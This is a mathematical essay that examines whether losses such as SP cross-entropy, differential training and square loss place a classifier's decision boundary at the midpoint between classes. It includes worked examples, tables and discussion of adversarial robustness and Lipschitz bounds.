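The proof uses the fact that w is a weighted sum of the samples, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other. B is the sum of those weights. Since every sample has the coordinate Δ_k along r_k, the component of w in that direction is BΔ_k. This component makes w longer without helping to separate the classes, so it reduces the margin.

Take one sample at (21, 1) and another at (19, 1). The best boundary is the vertical line through 20, with w = (1, 0), b = −20 and a margin of 1. Cross-entropy training tends instead to

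w = (1, −10), b = −10

The scores are 21 − 10 − 10 = 1 and 19 − 10 − 10 = −1. The score at the midpoint, (20, 1), is 0, so the boundary passes through it and the two margins are equal. But each margin is only 1/√101, or 0.0995, about a tenth of the largest possible. The theorem gives the same value with γ = 1, Δ = 1 and B = −10.

The boundary is faulty because it is tilted. Scores of 1 and −1 require a first weight of 1 and a total offset of −20. The SVM puts the whole offset into the bias, which makes ‖w‖² + b² equal to 401. But the second coordinate is always 1, so its weight can serve as a second bias. Splitting the offset into −10 and −10 reduces ‖w‖² + b² to 201. It also tilts the boundary by 84°, which leaves only a tenth of the margin, as in the earlier table of tilted lines.

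Nar and colleagues infer that a poor margin becomes more likely as the data occupy fewer dimensions, because the sum of the Δ_k² then has more terms. But B is not fixed, and it shrinks as the sum grows. Changing the shared second coordinate in the example shows the effect:

| Second coordinate of both samples | Limiting w | Limiting b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | −20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (1, −10) | −10 | 0.10 |
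| 10 | (1, −1.98) | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| 100 | (1, −0.20) | −0.002 | 0.98 |

When the shared coordinate is 100, a tiny weight on it supplies almost all of the offset, so the boundary is nearly vertical again. The failure the theorem describes is real, but more constant directions in the data do not necessarily make the margin worse.

Subtracting the average from the data avoids the problem in this example. The samples become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the limit has a margin of 1. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) prove more generally that the b² term doesn't cause this problem when the SVM boundary passes through the origin.

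Another option is to train the bias faster than the weights. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends the theory to a bias with its own learning rate, which changes how heavily the bias counts. If the bias learns 100 times as fast, b² counts only a hundredth as much, and the margin in the original example rises from 0.10 to 0.98. (Nar and colleagues propose a different remedy, differential training, which uses differences between samples of opposite classes so that the bias drops out.)

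Inputs are easy to centre before training, but a network's features change as it trains. Nar and colleagues trained a four-layer network to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10 and examined the 84 features in its penultimate layer. With gradient descent and momentum, the features varied in only two dimensions. With Adam or batch normalisation, which rescales the features during training, 20 dimensions captured almost all the variance.

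Directions without variation therefore seem to be common, but that alone doesn't make the margin poor. If the features lie in a flat subspace that passes through the origin, every Δ_k is zero and the theorem's bound is γ. Even where the theorem applies, it bounds only the feature margin, not the input margin.

### How fast does the boundary reach the midpoint?

These results all describe limits, which training may approach too slowly to matter. For two samples at −1 and 1, a linear classifier with score wx + b approaches the midpoint quickly. If it starts with w = 1.55 and b = 1.3, its boundary is at −0.84. With the exponential loss e^(−s), averaged over the two samples, and a step size of 0.05, a million steps of gradient descent bring the boundary to within about 0.000015 of zero. The sample with the larger loss has the larger gradient, and both samples affect the same bias, so gradient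 descent soon corrects any imbalance.

Imbalance between the classes slows this down. With ten copies of the sample at 1 and one at −1, the two classes' gradients on b cancel when b = ½ ln 10, or about 1.15. The maximum-margin boundary is still at zero, but the trained boundary approaches it only because w grows, and after a million steps it is still about 0.1 away. Vedantam and colleagues prove more generally that the bias tends to a constant that depends on the balance of support vectors between the classes, while the weights grow like log t.

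Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, show that a nonlinear network can be slow even when the samples are perfectly balanced. Their network has two neurons:

Φ(x) = [w₁x + b₁]₊ − [w₂x + b₂]₊

The brackets stand for the ReLU function. Training adjusts the four numbers inside them to lower the exponential loss on one sample at −1 and one at 1. The best boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1. The inputs are single numbers, so the boundary is a point and can't tilt.

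They first analyse gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the average loss ever falls below 0.5, which guarantees that both samples are on the correct side, the direction of (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) tends to (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Between the two samples, that network outputs x, so its boundary is at the midpoint. With ordinary gradient descent and a step size of at most 0.5, the boundary also tends to the midpoint for almost all starting weights with a loss below 0.5. But the difference between the network's margin and the best margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t.

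The cause is a division of labour between the neurons. After a finite number of steps, the first neuron is active only for the sample at 1 and the second only for the sample at −1. From then on, every step changes w₁ and b₁ by the same amount, so w₁ − b₁ stays constant. In the same way, w₂ + b₂ stays constant. The boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator tends to half the sum of the two constants, and the denominator grows like ln t. Unless the constants cancel, the boundary therefore approaches zero only at the rate 1/ln t. In the linear classifier, the sample with the lower score could correct the shared bias. Here neither sample affects the other's neuron, so nothing removes the offset left by the starting weights.

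Smorodinsky and colleagues also give an explicit bound, Theorem 5.2. It assumes a step size η of at most 0.3, zero starting biases, a starting w₁ between 2.7 and 3, and a starting w₂ between −0.5 and 0. After at least 7/η steps,

x*(t) ≥ 1 / (25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt))

With η = 0.05 and a million steps, the right-hand side is 1/86, or 0.0116. With η = 0.3 it is 0.0105. The boundary therefore can't be exactly central by then, and for η = 0.05 it can't come within 0.001 of the midpoint until about 10⁸⁵ steps. But the bound allows the boundary to be nearly central. A boundary 0.0116 from the midpoint would give the network 98.8% of the best possible margin.

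The actual offset is larger than the bound. The paper's update rules give these positions for starting weights of w₁ = 2.85 and w₂ = −0.25, with η = 0.05:

| Steps | Distance from the midpoint | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 600 | 0.21 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.165 | 0.016 |
| 1 million | 0.105 | 0.012 |
| 1 billion | 0.067 | 0.008 |
| 1 trillion | 0.050 | 0.006 |

The boundary starts at the midpoint because both biases are zero, but training first moves it away. The sample whose neuron has the smaller starting weight gets a lower score, so that neuron changes faster at first and the biases drift apart. The boundary slowly returns toward the midpoint only once the two neurons are changing at about the same rate. After a million steps, the margin is about 90% of the best margin.

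These starting weights are unusual under He initialisation, a standard scheme that here draws both weights from a normal distribution with variance 2 and sets the biases to zero. Smorodinsky and colleagues note that it meets the conditions of Theorem 5.2 "with constant probability", but that probability is only about 0.15%. The 1/ln t rate, however, holds for almost all starting weights with a loss below 0.5.

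To see what happens more typically, they ran gradient descent 10,000 times with He initialisation and η = 0.05. Both samples ended up on the correct side in 2,368 runs, all of which started with w₁ positive and w₂ negative. The neurons nearly balanced in every one of these runs, in most cases within a few hundred thousand steps. The numerator of x* then closely matched the predicted distribution, which is that of half the difference between the sizes of the two starting weights.

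In about 10% of the successful runs, the numerator settles at 1 or more. With a numerator of 1, getting within 0.01 of the midpoint takes a denominator of about 100, which requires roughly 10⁴⁴ steps. The median numerator is about 0.38, which puts the boundary roughly 0.03 from the midpoint after a million steps. A typical successful run therefore reaches about 97% of the best margin in a feasible time, but the last few per cent are practically unattainable. In the example of Nar and colleagues, the tilt reduces the margin by 90%, and longer training doesn't remove it because the tilt is part of the limit.

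For linear classifiers, Nacson and colleagues prove that enlarging the steps as the gradients shrink improves the convergence rate from 1/log t to log t/√t. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps could permanently switch off ReLU neurons in a nonlinear network. They also conjecture that larger networks are highly unlikely to centre their boundaries faster, since a larger network can contain their two-neuron network. Their proof covers only two neurons and two samples.

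## Which losses are designed to put the boundary at the midpoint, and how?

Cross-entropy always decreases as the score gap grows, so the boundary's position depends on how training proceeds. A loss with a finite optimum is smallest at one particular gap. If that gap is the same for both classes, the loss itself fixes a point on the boundary.

### Equal and opposite scores put zero in the middle

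Let s be the difference between the logits of two classes, A and B. It is positive where the network predicts A and negative where it predicts B. The last layer computes s as an affine function of the features, which means a weighted sum plus a constant: s = w·u + b. Suppose the loss is smallest at s = m for samples of A and at s = −m for samples of B, and that training reaches both targets:

w·u_A + b = m

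w·u_B + b = −m

Adding the equations and halving the result gives

w·(u_A + u_B)/2 + b = 0

The boundary therefore passes through the midpoint of the two feature vectors. This holds whatever the size of m, as long as both classes have the same m. With targets of 2 and −1, for example, the boundary would lie two thirds of the way from u_A to u_B. The equations don't determine the boundary's tilt when the features have more than one dimension.

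### The SP cross-entropy loss

Gao and colleagues obtain a finite optimum by adding a penalty to an existing loss. If ξ is the probability that softmax assigns to the correct one of two classes, their SP cross-entropy loss is

L = −log ξ + η[ξ² + (1 − ξ)²]

The logarithm rewards confidence, while the penalty is smallest at ξ = ½ and grows as the network becomes more certain. The positive number η sets the balance between them. The derivative of L with respect to ξ is zero when

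4ηξ² − 2ηξ − 1 = 0

The only positive solution is

ξ* = (η + √(η² + 4η)) / (4η)

This is a minimum, because the second derivative, 1/ξ² + 4η, is always positive. The minimizing ξ is below 1 only if √(η² + 4η) is less than 3η, which requires η > 0.5. With a smaller η, the loss keeps falling until ξ = 1, as cross-entropy does. At η = 1, the optimum is (1 + √5)/4, or 0.809. The corresponding logit gap is ln(0.809/0.191) = 1.44, so the targets are 1.44 and −1.44.

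The penalty never exceeds η, so the loss levels off when the score is too high. At η = 1, the loss is 0.90 at the optimal score of 1.44 and approaches only 1.00 at full confidence. The gradient that should bring an overconfident score back down therefore shrinks as the score grows.

In the proof of their Theorem 3, Gao and colleagues use a shorter loss, −log ξ + ηξ², under the same name. Its optimum is different:

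ξ* = 1/√(2η)

This value is below 1 when η > 0.5 but above ½ only when η < 2. The range of usable penalties is therefore much narrower:

| η | Two-term penalty: ξ* | Logit gap | One-term penalty: ξ* | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 2.79 | 0.91 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.44 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.25 | −1.10 |

At η = 8, a network that minimised the one-term loss on one sample from each class would place its boundary at the midpoint but misclassify both samples. With the two-term penalty, the optimum approaches ½ as η grows but never falls below it.

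### The SP focal loss

For their experiments Gao and colleagues mostly use a variant built on focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. The SP focal loss is

L = −α(1 − ξ)^γ log ξ + ηξ²

with α = 0.25 and γ = 2, the usual settings for focal loss. (They write the penalty as the squared norm of the softmax output, but their gradient formula counts only the correct class's probability.) The optimum has no simple formula. Setting the gradient to zero and dividing by 1 − ξ gives

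0.25(1 − ξ)(1 − ξ − 2ξ log ξ) = 2ηξ²

One of their demonstrations uses η = 0.03, which gives the solution ξ = 0.77. For two classes, this corresponds to a logit gap of 1.22.

With focal loss, every positive η gives a finite optimum, because the loss is so flat near full confidence that even a tiny penalty outweighs it there. With two classes, however, the optimum is on the correct side of the boundary only if η is below about 0.30.

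### The midpoint theorems

Lemma 1 states that if a two-class network trained with an SP loss has only one training sample per class, its boundary passes through the midpoint of the two samples' features. The proof is the pair of equations above, and it needs these assumptions:

- The last layer is affine.
- Training reaches the minimum of the loss on both samples.
- The minimum is at a finite logit gap on the correct side, and the gap is the same for both classes.

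Gao and colleagues set the two logits to z₀ and −z₀. Theorem 3 supports this step by showing that such a pair is a stationary point of the loss, where the gradient is zero. There are infinitely many others, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. For example, the pairs (0.72, −0.72) and (1.44, 0) both have a difference of 1.44, so they give the same loss. The lemma still holds, because the boundary also depends only on the difference.

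Corollaries 1 and 2 apply the idea to inputs at −1 and 1, with the SP cross-entropy loss and the SP focal loss respectively. Each states that the network converges to a boundary at x = 0. The proof of Corollary 1 writes the score as 2(wx + b) − 1 and sets the gradients with respect to w and b to zero. Each sample must then be at its own optimum:

2(w + b) − 1 = m

2(−w + b) − 1 = −m

The solution is b = ½ and w = m/2, so the score is mx and the boundary is at zero. The proof identifies this solution without analyzing the training process. For this linear score, gradient descent with small steps also reaches it, because the scores at −1 and 1 change independently and each has only one stationary point.

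The corollaries refer to a neural network, but the proof assumes a score that is linear in x. Without that assumption, the boundary can stop away from the midpoint between the samples, as it does in the two-neuron ReLU network of Smorodinsky and colleagues. This network has the same two training samples, and its features are the outputs of its two neurons. If it starts from the weights in the earlier table, 2.85 and −0.25, with zero biases, and is trained with SP cross-entropy with η = 1 instead of the exponential loss, small gradient steps bring both samples to the optimal gap of 1.44. Both gradients are then zero, so the boundary stops at x = 0.43. The features of the two samples are (1.44, 0) and (0, 1.44), and the boundary in feature space passes through their midpoint, (0.72, 0.72), as Lemma 1 requires, but no input produces those features. With the exponential loss, the boundary was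 0.105 from the centre after a million steps and still moving towards it.

Theorem 2 extends the lemma to any number of classes and samples. If the SP loss reaches its lower bound on the whole training set, the boundary passes through the midpoint of any two samples' features (the samples must belong to different classes). The theorem assumes that at the minimum the correct logit exceeds every other logit by the same amount, m, for every sample. Its proof has two steps:

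1. Take a sample of class i and a sample of class j. The difference z_i − z_j is m at the first sample and −m at the other. The difference is affine in the features, so it is zero at their midpoint.
2. For any third class k, z_i − z_k is m at the sample of class i. It is zero at the sample of class j, where i and k are both wrong and have equal logits. At the midpoint it is therefore m/2, so class k is behind and the tie between i and j decides the prediction.

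Gao and colleagues give only the first step, but without the second the tie might have no effect on the prediction.

The midpoint result assumes that every wrong class has the same logit, but the SP focal loss does not guarantee this. Its gradient formula includes only the correct class's probability. With three classes, a correct-class probability of 0.77 therefore gives the same loss whether the other two probabilities are 0.20 and 0.03 or both 0.115. A network can reach the lower bound with an uneven split, in which case the midpoint result may not hold. A penalty on the squares of all the probabilities would favour the even split.

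Reaching the lower bound also requires every sample of a class to have exactly the same score, so in the two-class case the features of each class must lie on a flat surface parallel to the boundary. Inputs usually don't, so the earlier layers of the network have to rearrange them first. For example, if one class has samples at −5 and −1 and the other has samples at 1 and 2, the four midpoints between opposite-class samples are −2, −1.5, 0 and 0.5, and no single threshold equals all of them.

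### Line segments and two moons

The theorems describe an optimum, so Gao and colleagues also show what training does on two small datasets. On the earlier line-segment data, cross-entropy had left the boundary off-centre. Focal loss produced a wider band of low confidence, but the boundary was still close to the samples and the band still narrowed during training. From the same starting weights, SP focal loss produced a boundary parallel to the segments, and most of the last layer's weights settled at finite values.

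The other dataset, two moons, consists of two interlocking crescents that no straight line can separate. Gao and colleagues trained a two-layer network on it with η = 0.03. The SP boundary followed the curve of the crescents and ran closer to the middle of the gap than the boundaries from cross-entropy and focal loss. Both demonstrations consist of plots, without measured margins. The plots are consistent with the theory, but they don't show how much larger the margins are or how often training produces such a boundary.

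### Differential training

Nar and colleagues use a different mechanism, which doesn't need a finite optimum. They point out that with one sample x from one class and one sample y from the other, the best direction for w is x − y. Gradient descent on cross-entropy instead adds a multiple of x to w and subtracts a multiple of y, and the two multiples usually differ. The samples in the earlier example, (21, 1) and (19, 1), have the same second coordinate, so any difference between the multiples changes the weight on that coordinate and tilts the boundary.

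Differential training puts only the differences into the loss. For a linear classifier, with samples x_i in one class and y_j in the other, it minimises

Σ_i Σ_j log(1 + exp(−w·(x_i − y_j)))

Nar and colleagues prove that if the classes are linearly separable and the learning rate is small enough, the direction of w converges to that of the hard-margin SVM. The proof has two steps:

1. Treat each difference x_i − y_j as a sample with label +1. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues on classifiers without a bias, w tends to the direction of the shortest vector for which w·(x_i − y_j) ≥ 1 for every pair.
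2. The SVM requires w·x_i + b ≥ 1 and w·y_j + b ≤ −1. A suitable b exists exactly when w·(x_i − y_j) ≥ 2 for every pair. Apart from the factor of 2, this is the same problem, so the solutions have the same direction.

The bias drops out of the differences, so it has to come afterwards, from a formula:

b = −½ min_i w·x_i − ½ max_j w·y_j

The formula puts the boundary halfway between the lowest-scoring sample of one class and the highest-scoring sample of the other. The samples (21, 1) and (19, 1) differ by (2, 0), so if w starts at zero, it grows only along the first coordinate. The boundary then falls at 20 on that coordinate, with the full margin of 1. Cross-entropy training tended to a margin of 0.0995.

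Training therefore only has to find the direction. In the earlier example with ten copies of one sample, the boundary drifted slowly towards the midpoint, but the bias formula centres it as soon as w has the right sign. One can also choose a different b to trade one kind of error for the other. The direction may still converge slowly, because the logistic loss on the differences has no finite optimum.

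The drawback is the number of pairs, since two classes with 5,000 images each form 25 million. Nar and colleagues found that a few per cent of the pairs were enough to match the test accuracy of cross-entropy in classifying two CIFAR-10 classes. They also proved that stochastic gradient descent can separate the classes after one step on a single pair if the gap between the classes is at least five times the largest distance between two samples of the same class. Photographs rarely meet this condition, so the result shows only that the number of pairs need not be an obstacle.

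For a neural network, the obvious extension is to replace each sample with its features. In their experiments, this did not produce a large margin in the input space. Nar and colleagues point out that nothing in the loss keeps the network's Lipschitz constant small, so a small change to the input can still cross a large feature margin. The version that did work for them is a squared loss:

Σ_i Σ_j (w·u(x_i) − w·u(y_j) − 1)²

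This loss has a finite optimum, where every pair has a score difference of 1. If the network reaches it, all samples of a class share one score, the bias formula makes the two scores ½ and −½, and the boundary passes through the feature midpoint of every opposite pair. The theorem about the SVM direction applies only to the logistic version of the loss with a linear classifier.

### Square loss, logit penalties and soft labels

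Several older training methods also have finite optima. The simplest is square loss, (s − y)², which is smallest when the score s equals the label y, either 1 or −1. For more than two classes, *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses targets spaced as far apart as possible on a sphere. With three classes, these are the corners of an equilateral triangle. The midpoint of two corners is equally close to both and farther from the third, so the midpoint argument still applies.

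Hu and colleagues study a very wide network with one hidden layer, inputs of length 1 and two classes separated by a gap. They prove that, with high probability, the trained network makes no errors and its boundary stays at least a distance C from every possible input of either class. C is positive and doesn't depend on the number of training samples. Unlike the midpoint theorems, this result covers inputs outside the training set. But it doesn't establish how C compares with half the gap, so the boundary may be far from the midpoint.

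Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, add a penalty on the logits to cross-entropy, which they call spectral decoupling. For two classes, with s multiplied by the label, the loss per sample is

log(1 + e^(−s)) + (λ/2)s²

The loss with the logit penalty has a finite optimum on the correct side for every positive λ, such as s = 3.36 at λ = 0.01. Gao and colleagues present this method as a special case of their SP loss, but their formula applies the penalty to the softmax output instead of the logits. For large scores, the logit penalty keeps growing while the SP penalty levels off.

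The logit penalty was originally meant to make networks use more of the available features. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on the two-moons dataset. When they shifted the crescents so that a straight line could separate them with a margin of 0.1, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone, and its boundary ran very close to the samples. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and Adam did not help. They argue that once one feature classifies an example correctly, the example's gradient becomes too small for the network to learn other features from it. With the logit penalty, the boundary became curved and its margin grew, although they describe the larger margin as a by-product.

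A variant of the penalty, (λ/2)(s − γ)², lets the user choose a target γ. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) describes tuning λ and γ separately for each class. This can give the two classes optima of different sizes, which moves the boundary away from the midpoint.

Label smoothing, a more common method, replaces the target probabilities 1 and 0 with softer ones, such as 0.9 and 0.1. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to adding a convex penalty on the logits to cross-entropy. The loss is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the targets, which for 0.9 and 0.1 means a gap of ln 9 between the two logits.

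| Loss for two classes | Optimal score gap |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None |
| SP cross-entropy, η = 1 | 1.44 |
| SP focal loss, η = 0.03 | 1.22 |
| Square loss, targets 1 and −1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy with logit penalty, λ = 0.01 | 3.36 |
| Label smoothing, targets 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.20 |

A loss with a finite optimum does not necessarily put the boundary at the midpoint. In adversarial distillation, a student network learns to give a perturbed image the same probabilities that a teacher network gives the original. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that the student's optimal logit gaps are finite, whereas the standard adversarial training loss has no finite minimiser. But the gaps depend on the teacher's confidence in each image. If the teacher is 95% confident in the class of one image and 70% confident in the class of an image from the other class,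 the student's optimal gaps are 2.94 and 0.85, and the boundary lies more than three quarters of the way from the first image's features to the second's.

### When the samples cannot all reach their targets

A linear classifier usually cannot give every sample of a class the same score, so its fit is a compromise. For the earlier samples at −5, −1, 1 and 2, minimising square loss puts the threshold at −0.75, halfway between the class averages, instead of at the maximum-margin position, 0. The difference comes from the sample at −5. It is so far on the correct side that it has almost no effect on cross-entropy, but square loss penalises its score for being too large.

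Beck and colleagues describe this compromise for linear classifiers in general. A convex loss with a finite optimum makes the scores cluster as tightly as possible around their targets. For normally distributed data, or for a quadratic loss on any data, they prove that the best weights point in the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ

μ is half the difference between the class averages when the classes are centred on the origin, and Σ describes how the data vary within a class. The strength of the penalty changes the length of w but not its direction. The quadratic result also applies to differences between samples from opposite classes, so the squared version of differential training finds Fisher's direction for a linear classifier instead of the SVM's. The theorem for normal data doesn't cover the SP losses because they are not convex in the score, but they are approximately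 quadratic near the optimum and should behave similarly.

Fisher's discriminant gives extra weight to directions in which the data vary little, and this can produce the tilt that Tanay and Griffin describe. Suppose the class averages are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the variances within each class are 1 and 0.01. Fisher's direction is (1, 10), so the boundary passes through the midpoint of the averages but is tilted 79° from their perpendicular bisector. Compared with the bisector, this boundary raises accuracy from 84% to 92% but reduces the distance from each average to the boundary from 1.0 to 0.2.

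## Do the midpoint theorems prove robustness?

In their theorems, Gao and colleagues conclude only that the boundary passes through the midpoint of the samples' features. This is narrower than their claim that a "robust boundary can be guaranteed by SP loss".

The two statements can agree only under a suitable meaning of "robust", and Gao and colleagues use two. In their introduction, a boundary is robust if the prediction stays the same on some open set around each training sample. Any network with continuous scores, including one trained with cross-entropy, meets this condition once it classifies the samples correctly, because a small enough change to the input cannot change which score is highest. Elsewhere, a boundary is robust if it sits in the middle of the gap between classes and maximises the margins on both sides. Only a boundary that is robust in this second sense offers protection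 against an attack of a given size, and the theorems don't establish this kind of robustness for inputs.

### A midpoint between features can lie next to an input

Take one sample at −1, the other at 1, and suppose that the layers before the last compute a single increasing feature φ with

φ(−1) = −1, φ(0.9) = 0, φ(1) = 1

and straight lines in between. Two ReLU neurons are enough to build it. The last layer multiplies φ by 1.44, so the scores are −1.44 and 1.44. These are the optimal scores for SP cross-entropy with η = 1, and the boundary is at φ = 0, exactly halfway between the two features. Lemma 1 holds. But the input whose feature is 0 is 0.9, so the sample at 1 has an input margin of 0.1. A boundary at x = 0 would give both samples a margin of 1.

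Replacing 0.9 with 0.999 shrinks the margin to 0.001 without changing the loss, which depends only on the scores at the two samples. The loss is also the same for both feature maps as for φ(x) = x, which would centre the boundary. Lemma 1 therefore implies no positive lower bound on the input margin. Gradient descent can produce a milder version of the problem by itself, as it did in the two-neuron ReLU network whose boundary stopped at 0.43.

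What goes wrong is that φ changes very quickly between 0.9 and 1. The Lipschitz constant of a feature map measures this. It is the smallest number L for which

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. The map above has L = 10, whereas φ(x) = x has L = 1.

Nar and colleagues met this problem with the logistic version of differential training. Their squared loss worked better, but its optimum has the same weakness, because the map φ above also minimises that loss when the last-layer weight is ½. They offer only a "partial explanation" for its success, which is that gradient descent on a squared loss is more likely to end at a feature map with a small Lipschitz constant. If so, the protection comes from the training process and not from the midpoint.

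In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) came close to testing feature-space centring directly. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy for 400 epochs, long after the training error had reached zero. The features of each class shrank towards their average, and the networks came to predict the class whose average was nearest. Between two classes, such a boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the line joining the averages, so it is central and has no tilt, which is more than Theorem 2 guarantees.

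A 10-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255 nevertheless cut accuracy on the training images to almost 0%. It moved the features from the average of the right class to near that of a wrong one, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely disturbed the features. The separation between clusters therefore protects against random changes to an image but not against adversarial ones.

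Adversarially trained networks in the same study also developed tight, evenly spaced clusters, and those clusters withstood the attack. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances ordinary accuracy against stable predictions, produced robust networks without such clusters. The arrangement of a network's features therefore doesn't determine whether it is robust.

### A finite optimum can preserve tilt

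With more than one feature, a boundary can pass through the midpoint at a steep tilt, which multiplies the feature margin by the cosine of the tilt. The theorems do not constrain the tilt, and a loss with a finite optimum can stop training from reducing it.

Suppose the two samples have the features (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and only the last layer is still being trained. Its score is w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + b. The second feature is zero for both samples, so w₂ affects neither score. Its gradient is therefore always zero, and if w₂ starts at 1, it stays at 1.

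| Last-layer weights | Tilt | Feature margin |
|---|---|---|
| SP cross-entropy at its optimum: (1.44, 1) | 35° | 0.82 |
| Cross-entropy on the way: (10, 1) | 6° | 0.995 |
| Cross-entropy in the limit: (∞, 1) | 0° | 1 |

Cross-entropy keeps increasing w₁, so w₂ eventually becomes negligible by comparison, although w₁ grows only like log t. SP cross-entropy stops increasing w₁ at 1.44, so the tilt remains. If w₂ starts at 10, the final tilt is 82° and the margin is 0.14. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, would shrink w₂ under either loss, but the midpoint theorems do not include it.

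*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for the inputs of deep networks. Around a training input x, a ReLU network without biases computes f(x) = Jx, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. A part of J that responds only to directions perpendicular to x contributes nothing to Jx, so the loss at x gives no gradient to remove it. An attacker can still move the input along those directions.

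To remove the unwanted part, Walker and colleagues add small random noise to x and penalise how much the output changes. As the noise shrinks, this becomes a penalty on the size of J. They also prove that a Jacobian whose rows are all multiples of x gives the largest possible local robustness. The proof replaces the network with its linear approximation at x and limits the offset, so it doesn't cover perturbations large enough to reach a region where the network behaves differently. The SP losses depend only on the output for x and don't penalise the size of J.

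### One distant sample can move the boundary

Theorem 2 also requires every training sample to reach the optimum. With two classes, this means the features of each class must lie on their own hyperplane, parallel to the boundary. When they don't, minimizing the loss requires a tradeoff between samples.

Square loss shows how far the compromise can stray. Put two samples of one class at −a and −1, with target −1, and a sample of the other class at 1, with target 1. For a linear score wx + b, the least-squares solution is

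w = (a + 3)/(a² + 3), b = (a − 1)/(a² + 3)

so the boundary is at

−b/w = −(a − 1)/(a + 3)

The maximum-margin boundary is at 0 for every a ≥ 1, since it depends only on the samples at −1 and 1. Under square loss, the boundary moves towards −1 as a grows, and the margin of the sample at −1 falls to 4/(a + 3). The sample at −a causes this shift even though it is the easiest of the three to classify. With a = 5, the centred score s = x would fit the targets at −1 and 1 exactly, but it would give the sample at −5 a score of −5 and a squared error of 16, whereas the least-squares solution has a total squared error of only 1.14.

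The SP losses level off at high confidence, so they penalise a distant sample much less. Minimising SP cross-entropy with η = 1 on the same three samples gives the boundaries in the third column:

| Position of the distant sample | Boundary, square loss | Boundary, SP cross-entropy | Maximum-margin boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.20 | −0.09 | 0 |
| −3 | −0.33 | −0.04 | 0 |
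| −5 | −0.50 | −0.002 | 0 |
| −37 | −0.90 | 0.000 | 0 |

A moderately distant sample still shifts the SP boundary, but a very distant one has almost no effect. This counts in favour of the SP losses over square loss. This behaviour follows from the flatness of the loss at high scores, not from Theorem 2, which doesn't use that flatness and whose assumption fails in every row but the first.

A deep network can rearrange its features until each class lies close to its own hyperplane, so the assumption may be nearly true in some networks. It is certainly false in one that Gao and colleagues trained, a ResNet-18 with SP focal loss. Its training accuracy on CINIC-10, a dataset of 270,000 small images, was 89.3%, so more than a tenth of the training images were on the wrong side of the boundary and could not be at the optimum. On CIFAR-10 the same architecture classified all the training images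 correctly, but that only requires each image to have a positive score gap, while Theorem 2 requires the gap to be the same for every image.

### The theorems do not cover training or new inputs

Theorem 3 doesn't say that gradient descent on the weights will lead a network to the optimal logits.

Training can stop elsewhere, for example when both neurons in the two-neuron network are inactive for both samples. The network then outputs 0 for each sample, and small changes to the weights don't alter that, so all the gradients are zero. Yet the SP cross-entropy loss with η = 1 is 1.19 per sample, above its minimum of 0.90. Training can also stall at high confidence, where the loss is nearly flat. At a score of 20, the gradient is about two billionths.

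Even a network at the exact optimum may have small margins on new inputs. If the boundary is at 0, halfway between training samples at −1 and 1, a test input at 0.05 has a margin of 0.05. The theorems constrain the features of training samples, but test features can fall anywhere between them. Su and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that the tight clusters seen in training don't appear on test images, and found that test features were even less clustered in adversarially trained networks. In practice, the adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues was far more robust on training images than on test images.

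### A Lipschitz bound turns a feature margin into an input margin

The missing link between features and inputs is a limit on how fast the features can change. Let L be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the feature map u. A perturbation δ moves the features by at most L‖δ‖. To change the prediction, it must move them at least as far as the feature margin, so

input margin ≥ feature margin / L

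The proof does not depend on where the boundary is, and the bound holds for test inputs as well as training samples. In the example with φ, both samples have a feature margin of 1 and L is 10, so the input margin is guaranteed to be at least 0.1. This bound is exact for the sample at 1 but far below the true margin of 1.9 for the sample at −1, because L is set by the steepest part of the map, which is far from −1.

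Equivalently, if K bounds the Lipschitz constant of a two-class score s, the input margin is at least |s(x)|/K. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives the bound in this form. With more classes, one score can rise while another falls, so the bound needs an extra factor. If L bounds the L2 Lipschitz constant of the full logit vector, the margin is at least the gap between the two largest logits divided by √2·L. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) proves that the factor for L-infinity is 2 instead of √2. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), improving these bounds requires knowing more about the network than its Lipschitz constant.

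With this condition added, a finite optimum becomes genuinely useful. Suppose every training sample in a two-class problem has a score of exactly m or −m, and let D be the smallest distance between samples of opposite classes. The score must change by 2m over a distance D, so K cannot be less than 2m/D. If K equals 2m/D, every training sample has an input margin of at least

m/K = D/2

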